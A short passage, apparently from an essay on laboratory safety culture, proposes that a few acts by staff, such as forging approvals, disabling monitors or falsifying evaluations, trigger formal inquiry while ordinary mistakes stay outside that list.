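The laboratory can recover some of the lost time by listing a few acts that trigger a formal inquiry the first time they occur: forging an approval, disabling a monitor to hide something, and falsifying an evaluation. Investigators still have to ask why the person did it, and colleagues need a safe way to report such acts. Meanwhile, the laboratory can stop a dangerous run at once without judging the engineer. The list has to stay short because adding ordinary mistakes would bring back the fear that the rest of the design is meant to remove.
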